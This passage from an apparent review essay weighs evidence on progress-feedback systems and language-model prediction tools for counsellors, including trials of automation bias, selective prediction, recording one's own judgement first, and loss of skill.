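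Alerts may work partly by making therapists less complacent. In an earlier trial described in de Jong and colleagues' 2024 review, therapists estimated each client's chances of improving at sessions one, five and ten. Without feedback, they were too optimistic at all three sessions. Therapists who received alerts and support tools had become less optimistic by session ten, and their clients did better.

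### Effects on symptoms and dropout

The largest meta-analysis is de Jong, Conijn and colleagues' *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out* (2021), which combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. It compared the improvement in symptoms with and without feedback and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the patients' scores, which gives an effect size that can be compared across questionnaires.

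| Clients and type of feedback | Effect size for symptoms |
|---|---|
| All clients, any feedback | 0.15 |
| Off-track clients, any feedback | 0.17 |
| Off-track clients, scores only | 0.04 |
| Off-track clients, scores and expected curve | 0.12 |
| Off-track clients, expected curve and support tools | 0.36 |

An effect of 0.15 is small, about one point on a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 points. However, it adds to the benefit of the therapy itself, and feedback costs little.

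Dropout was 20.9% with feedback and 24.5% without, so feedback prevented about one dropout for every 28 clients. Dropout here includes people who left the study but may have continued in therapy. The share of clients who got worse was 4.6% with feedback and 5.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. This is disappointing because the alerts are mainly meant to prevent deterioration.

Comparisons of different types of feedback suggest that telling therapists something is wrong does little unless they also get help working out what it is. This evidence is indirect because the studies being compared also differed in other ways, such as their clinics and countries.

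Some of the benefit may also come from the way researchers measured it. Many studies measured success with the same questionnaire that the therapist saw each week. Clients may answer differently when they know their therapist is watching their score, and therapists may concentrate on the problems that the questionnaire lists. The effect was 0.08 in studies that also used a separate questionnaire, compared with 0.19 in the others.

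*Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* (McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) lists other meta-analyses, with average effects from 0.07 to 0.40 for all clients and from 0.17 to 0.53 for those off track. The 0.53 comes from a team that pooled only its own studies. A review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, produced the 0.07 and found too little evidence to support feedback. McAleavey and colleagues still conclude that feedback probably helps a little on average, and that the benefit varies a great deal between clients and clinics.

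The results vary partly because many therapists ignore the feedback. Even in trials, up to half of them did not use it in treatment decisions, and in one trial a third never opened a report. Therapists who do look at an alert may not know what to do about it. In a British trial with 2,233 patients, therapists who received alerts had also learned to deal with obstacles to improvement in consultation with their supervisors. About 8% more patients improved reliably with feedback, and the extra cost of about £15 per patient was not statistically significant. By contrast, Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano found no benefit from alerts alone and suggested that they can demoralise therapists who receive no advice on how to respond. Feedback may have harmed some patients with severe mood or personality disorders.

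### The Trier Treatment Navigator

Ordinary progress feedback mostly reports measurements. The Trier Treatment Navigator, developed at a university outpatient clinic in Germany, also makes predictions about each client. It is therefore a closer precedent for language-model tools, although it uses questionnaires and older statistical methods.

*Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023) describes software that shows therapists a client's main problem areas and estimated risk of dropping out, next to the clinic's average, before treatment begins. It also recommends solving problems, building motivation, or a mixture of the two as the strategy for the first ten sessions. To do this, the software searches the records of 1,234 earlier patients for those most similar to the new client and compares how much they improved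 under each strategy. The therapist sees the comparison as a graph and is free to overrule the recommendation.

During treatment, the screen shows the client's symptoms at each session, the expected course and a line above which a bad outcome becomes more likely. According to *Why do patients go off track?*, the software recalculates this line after every session from the sixth to the thirtieth, using data only from similar patients who improved. If the client's symptoms rise above the line, a warning appears. Every five sessions, further questionnaires check for problems such as suicidal thoughts or a weak alliance with the therapist. The therapist can click on a warning to open worksheets and videos on dealing with the problem.

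*Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy* (Schwartz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the Navigator with 538 pairs of therapists and patients. Therapists had access to it for 335 of the patients and not for the other 203. The trial found no overall effect of feedback. But patients did better, by an effect size of about 0.3, when their therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions.

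Lutz et al. and McAleavey et al. mention the 0.3 from this trial but not the absence of an overall effect. The 0.3 is the weaker finding, because the trial randomized which patients' therapists had access to the Navigator, but the therapists chose whether to follow its advice. A problem-solving recommendation is easy to follow with a client who arrives eager to work on practical problems, and that client would probably do well anyway. To find out whether the advice itself helps, researchers would have to randomly assign clients to the recommended strategy or a different one.

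The overall result may understate how much the system can help. The same therapists treated patients with and without it, so anything they learned from the Navigator could have helped both groups. Feedback was more strongly related to outcomes when therapists rated it as useful. This could mean that it helped therapists who took it seriously, or that therapists gave better ratings when their patients were doing well.

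Predictions of the best treatment also tend to look better when tested on the patients used to build the model than on other patients. Lutz and colleagues collected studies that compared patients who happened to receive the treatment a model would have recommended with patients who did not. In two studies that tested a model on the same patients used to build it, the advantage of the recommended treatment was 0.40 and 0.47. In two that used other patients, it was 0.09 and 0.21, and neither result was statistically significant. The advantage was larger for patients with the strongest recommendations, about 0.33 and 0.38. A tool that made recommendations only for those patients might therefore be more useful than one that made them for everyone.

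### What carries over to language models

Progress feedback systems make it plausible that information about clients can help therapists, but most of these systems report clients' own answers to questions. A tool that reads transcripts has to infer those answers, so a client's score may appear to fall between sessions only because the tool made a different error in each one.

The choice of model can determine whether a tool finds a useful signal. Abdou and colleagues found a link between clients' messages and their symptoms using a larger model. When they repeated the analysis with an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary workstation, the link was inconsistent and often close to zero. A service that chooses a small model to keep transcripts on its own computers could therefore miss this link.

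A questionnaire can also add information from outside the session. A client may be cheerful with the counsellor and then report on the form that they have hardly slept all week. A transcript tool has only the session's conversation, so it can show what the counsellor missed, forgot or misjudged, but it has no access to what the client kept back.

Filling in a questionnaire can itself affect therapy. Clients told interviewers that it helped them decide what they wanted to talk about. In one study, topics clients rated as important came up sooner when therapists received feedback. Automatic predictions save clients the effort of answering, but remove this chance to reflect.

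The practical lessons from progress feedback probably apply to language models. Counsellors will need training and time to use the predictions, and each warning should come with a way to find out what is wrong. The success of support tools also suggests a use for a predicted alliance rating. In these tools, questions about the alliance usually follow an alert about symptoms and help explain it. A predicted rating could also help explain the alert by directing the counsellor to the sessions where the relationship may have gone wrong.

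### Predicting the answer or asking for it

The alliance questionnaire has only 12 items, so a counsellor could ask the client to fill it in instead of relying on a prediction of the answers. Prediction therefore needs to be shown to help when clients do not answer, find the forms a burden or hide what they think.

Missing answers are a problem, partly because the clients whose answers a counsellor most needs may be the least likely to give them. Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Novel Web-Based Intervention to Enhance Therapeutic Relationships*, ran a trial with 475 American adults already in therapy. They asked a random half to answer 12 questions after every session about their feelings towards the therapist, and encouraged them to discuss those feelings in therapy. In this group, 27% completed both later assessments, at five and ten weeks, compared with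 44% of the group that answered no questions after sessions. Those who stopped responding had started with a weaker personal relationship with their therapist and were less inclined to tell the therapist how they felt.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary service. The participants were unpaid volunteers from an online registry, and their therapists never received the answers. A client has more reason to fill in a form that the counsellor will read and discuss. The trial also found no benefit for psychological distress, which fits the view of McAleavey and colleagues that questionnaires alone do not improve therapy.

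By a rough calculation, a questionnaire will find more of the sessions that clients would rate in the bottom tenth for bond than a prediction tool will, as long as more than three in ten of those clients return it. The calculation assumes that the tool predicts clients' bond ratings as well as the alliance predictor does, that the scores follow bell curves, and that the tool flags the tenth of sessions with the lowest predicted scores. Such a tool would find about three in ten of the bottom-tenth sessions. It could still be useful for sessions without an answer, although it may do worse there because it learned from clients who did fill in the form.

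Therapists complain that questionnaires take time and are hard to fit into a working day. Avoiding this burden is a better reason to use prediction in some services than in others. A person who contacts a crisis line should not have to complete a form first, but a client who sees the same counsellor every week can reasonably spend a few minutes on one, perhaps once a month. A transcript tool also creates work, because someone has to obtain consent, record the session and check the result.

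Clients' reluctance to criticise is the hardest of these problems for either method. McAleavey and colleagues cite interviews in which clients said they had adjusted their answers to steer the treatment or manage the impression they made, and others in which clients worried about who would use the answers. Predictions can have the same problem, even though the client rates nothing, because developers train the alliance predictor to reproduce clients' ratings. If dissatisfied clients politely give a 4, the model learns to predict a 4 from conversations like theirs. Researchers would need to check predictions against something other than clients' ratings to find out whether transcripts show dissatisfaction that clients don't report on the questionnaire. For example, they could test whether clients with a low predicted rating but a high actual rating are more likely to leave therapy.

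Clients may also become more guarded if they know that software is analysing everything they say. Keeping one remark out of a transcript is harder for them than leaving a question on a form blank.

The two methods work best together when the counsellor uses the prediction to decide whom to ask. If the predicted bond is low, the counsellor could begin the next session by asking how the client feels about the work so far. If the prediction is wrong, the result is a short and probably harmless conversation. The counsellor should still ask when the predicted bond is high, because the tool tends to be wrong about clients who are polite but unhappy.

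### Direct evidence on aids for therapists

In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (August 2026), Lamm, Herbener and colleagues report a blinded pilot experiment testing whether a model could draft replies for therapists. The setting was internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients work through exercises online and a therapist answers their written messages. The researchers wrote five fictitious messages from patients with persistent physical symptoms. Psychologists from the treatment programme answered each message, and so did Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model that the team ran on its own computers without extra training.

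Fifty-four clinicians then rated the replies without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average for overall quality was 4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the psychologists. The model's replies scored higher for empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower for helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93). In their comments, clinicians described the model's replies as polished but generic, sometimes too empathetic, and not challenging enough. The lack of challenge matters because a patient sometimes needs a push to try something difficult, and replies without that push can still get high average ratings for quality.

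The result is encouraging for a model that was already old in 2026, and it suggests that drafts could save time, since the psychologists had taken a median of 18 minutes per reply. But Lamm and colleagues tested only the model's unedited first drafts. They did not measure how long a therapist would need to check and improve a draft or, since no patients took part, whether patients would benefit. The experiment also offers little evidence about predictions meant to inform a counsellor, because it tested the writing of replies, which is part of treatment.

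*Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions*, by Sadeh-Sharvit, Camp and colleagues (2023), is the closest thing to an outcome trial of a tool that analyses sessions. The researchers tested a commercial product from Eleos Health, which employed some of them. The software transcribed and summarised sessions, gave therapists feedback on the techniques they had used, displayed patients' questionnaire results and drafted the therapists' notes. The trial took place at a community clinic in Missouri with 47 adults who had depression or anxiety.

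After two months, depression scores had fallen by 34% in the group with the software and 20% in the group without it. Anxiety scores had fallen by 29% with the software and 8% without it. Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues conclude that therapy with the platform was more effective, but they found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how much either score changed. Only 16 patients in each group provided outcome data. The software group ended with an average depression score of 6.0 on a 27-point scale, compared with 6.7 in the other group, and part of its larger improvement came from its higher starting score.

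Therapists could also choose which group to join, so the more enthusiastic or better organised ones may have chosen the software. This could help explain why patients in the software group attended more sessions, an average of 5.2 against 3.1 in the other group. Even if the benefit was real, nobody could tell whether it came from the analysis of the sessions, the questionnaires or the time saved on notes. The questionnaires alone would make the product a form of progress feedback.

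Other research has not established whether predictions help counsellors help their clients. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (2026), a systematic review, found ten studies of models that supported treatment, of which five used invented cases and four followed people over time. Their topics included chatbots for anxiety, help with journaling, and feedback on role-play for suicide-prevention training. None gave counsellors predictions about their own clients. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*, a 2022 research protocol, describes a plan to develop and evaluate software that rates therapists' technique from recordings, but contains no results.

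No published trial has measured whether clients do better when counsellors receive a language model's predictions from session transcripts. High ratings for a model's output cannot replace such a trial, because a client may still leave therapy at the same point as before even when experts agree that an explanation is faithful or a reply is empathetic.

A useful trial would have to be much larger than those so far. If predictions helped as much as progress feedback does on average, with an effect of 0.15, researchers would need about 700 clients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the effect were 0.36, as it is for support tools with off-track clients, about 120 per group would be enough. Researchers should measure the outcome with a questionnaire that counsellors do not see during treatment, and record how often counsellors open the predictions and what they do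 next. The trial should also include a group whose counsellors receive the clients' own answers, to test whether a prediction tool helps more than a cheap questionnaire.

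## Whether counsellors notice when the tool is wrong

If a prediction tool only informs the counsellor, clients are protected only when the counsellor catches its mistakes. A counsellor would have had to disagree with a reassuring number, presented with quotations from the session, to catch the alliance predictor's three-point error about the client who overslept.

Counsellors can go wrong with such a tool in three ways:

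- Commission: the counsellor follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it.
- Omission: the counsellor overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it.
- Rejecting good advice: the tool is right, but the counsellor ignores it.

Van Zyl (2026) explains in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that automation bias consists of errors of commission and omission. A counsellor who ignored every prediction would avoid automation bias but gain nothing from the tool.

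### Evidence from counsellors and mental-health care

Practising counsellors notice some errors. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) reports a four-week field test of an AI assistant for email counselling, in which trained students played the clients. Mistakes in the generated text quickly undermined the counsellors' trust. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomised study of more than 90 novice counsellors, some of the more experienced participants rejected the AI's suggestions as unsuitable for high-risk clients. Others began to doubt themselves, including one who thought the AI's alternative replies were more well-rounded than their own.

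These observations do not show how many errors the counsellors missed. They also concern written text, in which a counsellor can see that a sentence is clumsy or false, whereas a predicted score of 3.7 has no such visible faults. Researchers have to plant errors to measure how often people miss them, and the experiments that did so mostly involved physicians and other clinicians. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about counsellors.

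Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, tested how easily AI advice changes physicians' treatment decisions. They gave 420 American primary care physicians a description of a patient with symptoms of depression or ADHD. Each physician first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral, then saw a randomly assigned recommendation from a fictional AI tool and made a final decision.

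| First judgement | Tool's advice | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | Treat | 67% (20 of 30) | 27% |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | 18% (6 of 33) | 6% |
| Treat | Do not treat | 22% (39 of 181) | 27% |
| Treat | Treat | 5% (8 of 176) | 7% |

The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages and confidence intervals. The most striking result, that two thirds switched to treating, comes from only 30 physicians, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Some of the 30 would have changed their minds anyway, as 18% did when the tool agreed with them.

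Advice to treat influenced physicians more than advice not to treat. Contrary advice raised the share who changed their decision by 48 percentage points among physicians who had not planned to treat, and by 17 points among those who had. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may fear being held liable if they decline a treatment that a tool has recommended.

Twenty physicians switched to treating on the tool's advice, but only eight of the 30 said that the tool had made a difference. Some may not have noticed its influence or wanted to admit it. Among physicians whom the tool advised against treating, however, slightly more reported an influence than changed their decision. A longer explanation of the tool made no difference to either outcome. The experiment had no right answer, so it shows that the advice swayed physicians but not that it led them into error.

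Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, with and without recommendations. The researchers had an answer key, because five specialists had already scored each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. A third of the recommendations were deliberately poor.

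Without a recommendation, the clinicians' choices scored 0.36 on average. Wrong recommendations lowered the score to 0.30. Correct ones raised it only to 0.38, an increase that could be due to chance. Clinicians who followed every correct recommendation would have scored 1 on those cases. Overall, the clinicians did no better with the tool than without it, and much worse than the simulated tool would have done alone (0.67). They therefore lost more by rejecting correct recommendations than by following wrong ones. This conclusion depends on the specialists being right, and experienced psychiatrists can reasonably disagree about antidepressants.

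Explanations did not help the clinicians catch mistakes. The lowest score, 0.26, came from wrong recommendations presented with four facts from the patient's history that supposedly supported them. The alliance predictor's quotations from a session are a similar kind of explanation. The clinicians were also almost equally confident in their choices with correct, incorrect and no recommendations, so they could not use their confidence to tell when a recommendation was wrong.

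Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that uses a small language model to underline sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism. The tool then suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it has found. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

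The clinicians were right in 62.5% of decisions when the tool's suggestion was correct, 40.0% when it was wrong, and 66.7% when they worked without the tool. Chance could easily explain these differences, because only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion. Those decisions also concerned just two children, whose cases may have been harder for anyone to judge. In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Two of six clinicians reached the right decision in that case when the tool wrongly suggested otherwise, but only three of six did so without the tool.

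When the tool was wrong, trainees made the wrong decision all four times, while fully trained clinicians were right in four of six decisions. The difference was statistically significant but needs to be tested again with more people. Confidence was again a poor guide to whether the tool was right, averaging 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2 when the tool was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

Psychologists may be harder to sway than physicians working outside their speciality. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students a mock AI system's patient assessments and triage recommendations. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept recommendations that matched their first diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match it.

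This kind of scepticism protects clients when the professional is right and the tool is wrong, but not when both make the same mistake. That is a particular risk with the alliance, because therapists and the alliance predictor can both be too optimistic. A counsellor who thought a session had gone well would have little reason to question an overly high score, and might dismiss a correct low score that could have helped the client.

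### Faulty advice in other fields

A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether physicians catch a modern language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half received ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

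Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases in the faulty-advice group contained a planted error, so the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large.

An older experiment with mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced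 the effect but did not remove it. The size of the effect may not carry over to clinics, where errors are rarer and have consequences for patients.

Errors of omission are harder to study because nothing wrong appears on the screen. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many errors, but it suggests that people search less carefully when software has already searched. A counsellor could likewise read a long chat less carefully when it has no risk flag.

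Other studies show professionals giving too little weight to good advice. A team led by Pranav Rajpurkar studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the AI outperformed most of them, but using it did not improve their average performance because they underweighted its output. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts its own small sample, mostly nurses, with the 223 dermatologists in another study, who relied little on AI advice. Its participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

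Part of the problem is how people take advice in general. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A supervisor's mistaken opinion could therefore mislead a counsellor just as a tool's wrong prediction could.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which some doctors received assessments written by a language model. A statistical classifier could not distinguish these doctors' clinical notes from those of doctors who did not receive the assessments, which suggests that they were not just copying the model. However, the comparison does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

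Counsellors who checked each output carefully would still miss some faults, because these are visible only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used one model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, the evaluation found that the model missed two thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall pattern. Finding such faults is a task for the organisation that runs the tool.

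AI support has improved accuracy where people can check it quickly. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sánchez suggests that this works because the software marks a spot that the radiologist can inspect, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a counsellor will more easily catch a tool's mistakes when it points to a client's remark about saving up tablets than when it gives a risk score for the whole session.

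### Withholding uncertain predictions

In selective prediction, the tool hides an output that is likely to be wrong and leaves the judgement to the counsellor. A developer might set the tool to hide an output when the model assigns it a low probability, or when repeated runs or different models give different answers. This should prevent errors of commission, since counsellors cannot follow a prediction they do not see. Developers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that people who see no prediction decide as they would without the tool.

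*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians had to decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each calls for a different drug, so the clinicians made three separate treatment decisions per patient.

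Each clinician treated nine patients, drawn from 45 real cases. They treated the first three without AI. For the other six, a tool gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three diseases, and in three of these cases at least one score was potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the tool replaced the harmful scores with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

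The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid every wrong score and a few correct ones (about 11% of those hidden) to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only decisions where the tool's score was wrong or hidden.

| | No AI | Harmful scores shown | Harmful scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when they should not have (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
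| Left untreated when they needed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores recovered some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap (55% compared with 62% without AI) could be due to chance. All the improvement came from clinicians avoiding unnecessary treatment. Clinicians missed needed treatment about as often when the tool hid a wrong score as when it showed one, and significantly more often than when they worked without AI.

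Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly more difficult when the tool withheld scores.

Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of missed treatment was only 2 percentage points higher with hidden scores than without AI, compared with 13 points among those new to such tools. Experience may have taught the first group what a missing score means, but that group also included more men, physicians and older people. Everyone treated the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also have contributed to the later errors. Tiredness would not explain the difference between the two groups with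 AI, because researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

The finding matters for counselling because a tool might estimate several things about one client, such as alliance, depression and suicide risk. If it shows estimates of alliance and depression but withholds the one for suicide risk, the counsellor could think less about suicide than they would without the tool. A message such as "This tool cannot assess suicide risk from this session. Has the client been asked?" might be safer, but researchers would need to test whether it prevents the error.

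A real tool would also be much worse at choosing which answers to hide, because it would not have the right answers to check against. For example, hiding only inconsistent answers would not have hidden the mistakes Mixtral made with the simplest prompt on the highest-risk crisis chats, because it repeated them in every run.

### Showing how certain the tool is

A tool can show an uncertain prediction with a probability or a range instead of hiding it, so that the counsellor can give it less weight. This depends on calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 clients a 70% chance of leaving therapy early, about 70 of them will do so.

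Showing a range could make a predicted alliance rating much harder to misread. The alliance predictor's typical error for bond is about 0.8 points. If its errors follow a bell curve, a prediction of 3.7 means the client's actual rating has about a two-in-three chance of being between 2.9 and 4.5. This range extends well below and above the average of 4.07, so the counsellor can see that the prediction is little help in judging whether the bond is weak or strong.

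Showing clinicians numbers was not enough to protect them from the tools' errors in these experiments. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw a score from 0 to 100 for each disease and still made more mistakes when the scores were wrong. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, the top recommendation always had a predicted chance of 70% to 80% that the patient would stay on the drug, so the numbers could not help psychiatrists tell good recommendations from bad ones. Neither study compared displays with and without such numbers, so they cannot show whether a well-calibrated display would have helped.

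In Rajpurkar's research on radiologists, AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while uncertain AI output made radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar proposes showing AI assistance only when the clinician is unsure. Leroy and colleagues instead plan to display their autism tool's uncertainty, citing research in which such cues helped people trust AI more appropriately. It is still unclear whether counselling tools should show uncertain predictions with a warning or leave them out.

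### Recording a judgement first

A service can require counsellors to record their own view before they see the prediction. They can then compare the two, and any difference is a reason to look at the session again.

The clearest test of this comes from teaching. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups of 80. One group judged classroom situations before seeing AI advice, another saw the advice first, and a third had no AI. For each situation, the trainees chose a teaching plan and the reason for it from lists of four. A panel of seven experts had approved the correct answers, and half of the 12 AI recommendations contradicted them. In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice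 treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

When the advice was misleading, trainees who made their own judgement before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct answer, compared with those who saw the advice first. Their odds of copying both the wrong plan and the wrong reason were 60% lower. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, with 0.82 times the odds of a fully correct answer. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a ratio as low as 0.60, which would be a meaningful drop in accuracy.

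This possible drawback also appears in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American physicians used a version of GPT-4 to diagnose fictional patients. The model compared its analysis with theirs and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% if they judged before seeing the model's analysis, and 85% if they saw it first. The difference between the last two scores was not significant, but physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task that affect a patient most directly.

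Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's advice, and the model alone scored 87%. Seeing good advice early helps. Together, the two experiments suggest that making a judgement before seeing the tool's advice is more useful when the tool is often wrong. Current tools are often wrong about how clients see the alliance and about who will attempt suicide.

People who record a judgement do not always stick to it when they should. All the physicians in Ryan and colleagues' experiment had recorded a judgement, but two thirds of those who had decided against treatment switched when the tool recommended it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing any AI feedback. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points (9.6 among students), while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points.

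The model should not receive the counsellor's judgement before it makes its own prediction. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. The model had instructions to ignore the physician's view but sometimes followed it. A counsellor could easily mistake such agreement for independent confirmation.

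With an alliance tool, the counsellor's judgement is simple to separate from the model's. Counsellors could fill in their version of the 12-item questionnaire after the session, as counsellors in Li and colleagues' study usually did, and the software could keep the answers from the model. A single rating of the bond would take less time. Over many sessions, the service could also see how often counsellors changed their minds after reading a prediction. Where the client had filled in the questionnaire too, the service could check whether the change brought the counsellor closer to the client's view.

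### Training and warnings

Training can teach counsellors what a tool measures, which mistakes it tends to make and how to check its output. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned how language models work and how to evaluate their answers critically, but faulty advice still misled them. Sánchez points out that this does not prove training is useless, because the trial had no untrained group, which might have done even worse.

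A short warning takes less effort to provide, and resembles the disclaimers that many tools display. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested one on members of the public, who classified images of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one type of image. People who were warned that the AI could be wrong made errors on 32% of these images, compared with 35% for people who were not warned and only 4% for people without AI help. In the second phase, the error rates were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% for people who had never had AI help. The warning therefore did little while people were first using the advice, but seems to have reduced how much of the AI's bias they took on. A disclaimer might similarly do little to prevent errors in a counsellor's current session.

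Knowing more about AI can also make people more sceptical of it without making them more accurate. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were more confident, but their choices were slightly worse.

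Counsellors may therefore need practice in telling good predictions from bad ones more than they need general lessons about AI. They could review past sessions that clients have rated, judge whether to believe the tool's prediction, and then see the client's rating. This would let them learn, for example, that politeness causes errors in the alliance predictor. None of these experiments tested this kind of training.

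### Loss of skill

Long use of a tool could weaken the skills that counsellors need to correct it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for routine use. The share in which the doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it.

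van Zyl treats this as a warning for psychologists, who might form fewer diagnostic ideas of their own if software always supplies them. That is an inference from medicine, because nobody has measured such a loss in psychologists. The colonoscopy result is itself uncertain. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall, and three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts.

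Counsellors would feel a loss of skill most during the session. If they get used to learning from a later report that a client was unhappy, they may become less alert to the signs while there is still time to respond. Trainees who begin with the software's view of a client may never learn to form their own, a different risk that van Zyl calls an inhibition to upskilling. A service could test for both problems by asking counsellors to rate the alliance after some sessions without the tool, and checking over the years whether their ratings move closer to the clients' or further away.

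## The argument for leaving decisions to the counsellor

Counsellors miss many of a tool's mistakes, so the case for leaving decisions to them cannot rest on their vigilance alone. Developers and critics of prediction tools give other reasons too, and together these form an argument with five premises:

1. A wrong diagnosis or treatment harms a client more than a wrong hint to the counsellor does.
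2. Models make mistakes often enough for this difference to matter.
3. The counsellor knows things that the model does not, and can correct it.
4. Someone who is answerable to the client must make the decision.
5. The client agreed to accept help from a person.

If all five premises are true, a prediction tool should inform the counsellor, and the counsellor should diagnose and treat. Premises 1 to 3 concern which arrangement leaves clients better off. Premises 4 and 5 concern what a service owes its clients, and could be true even if clients did equally well under either arrangement.

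### Premise 1: wrong decisions harm more than wrong hints

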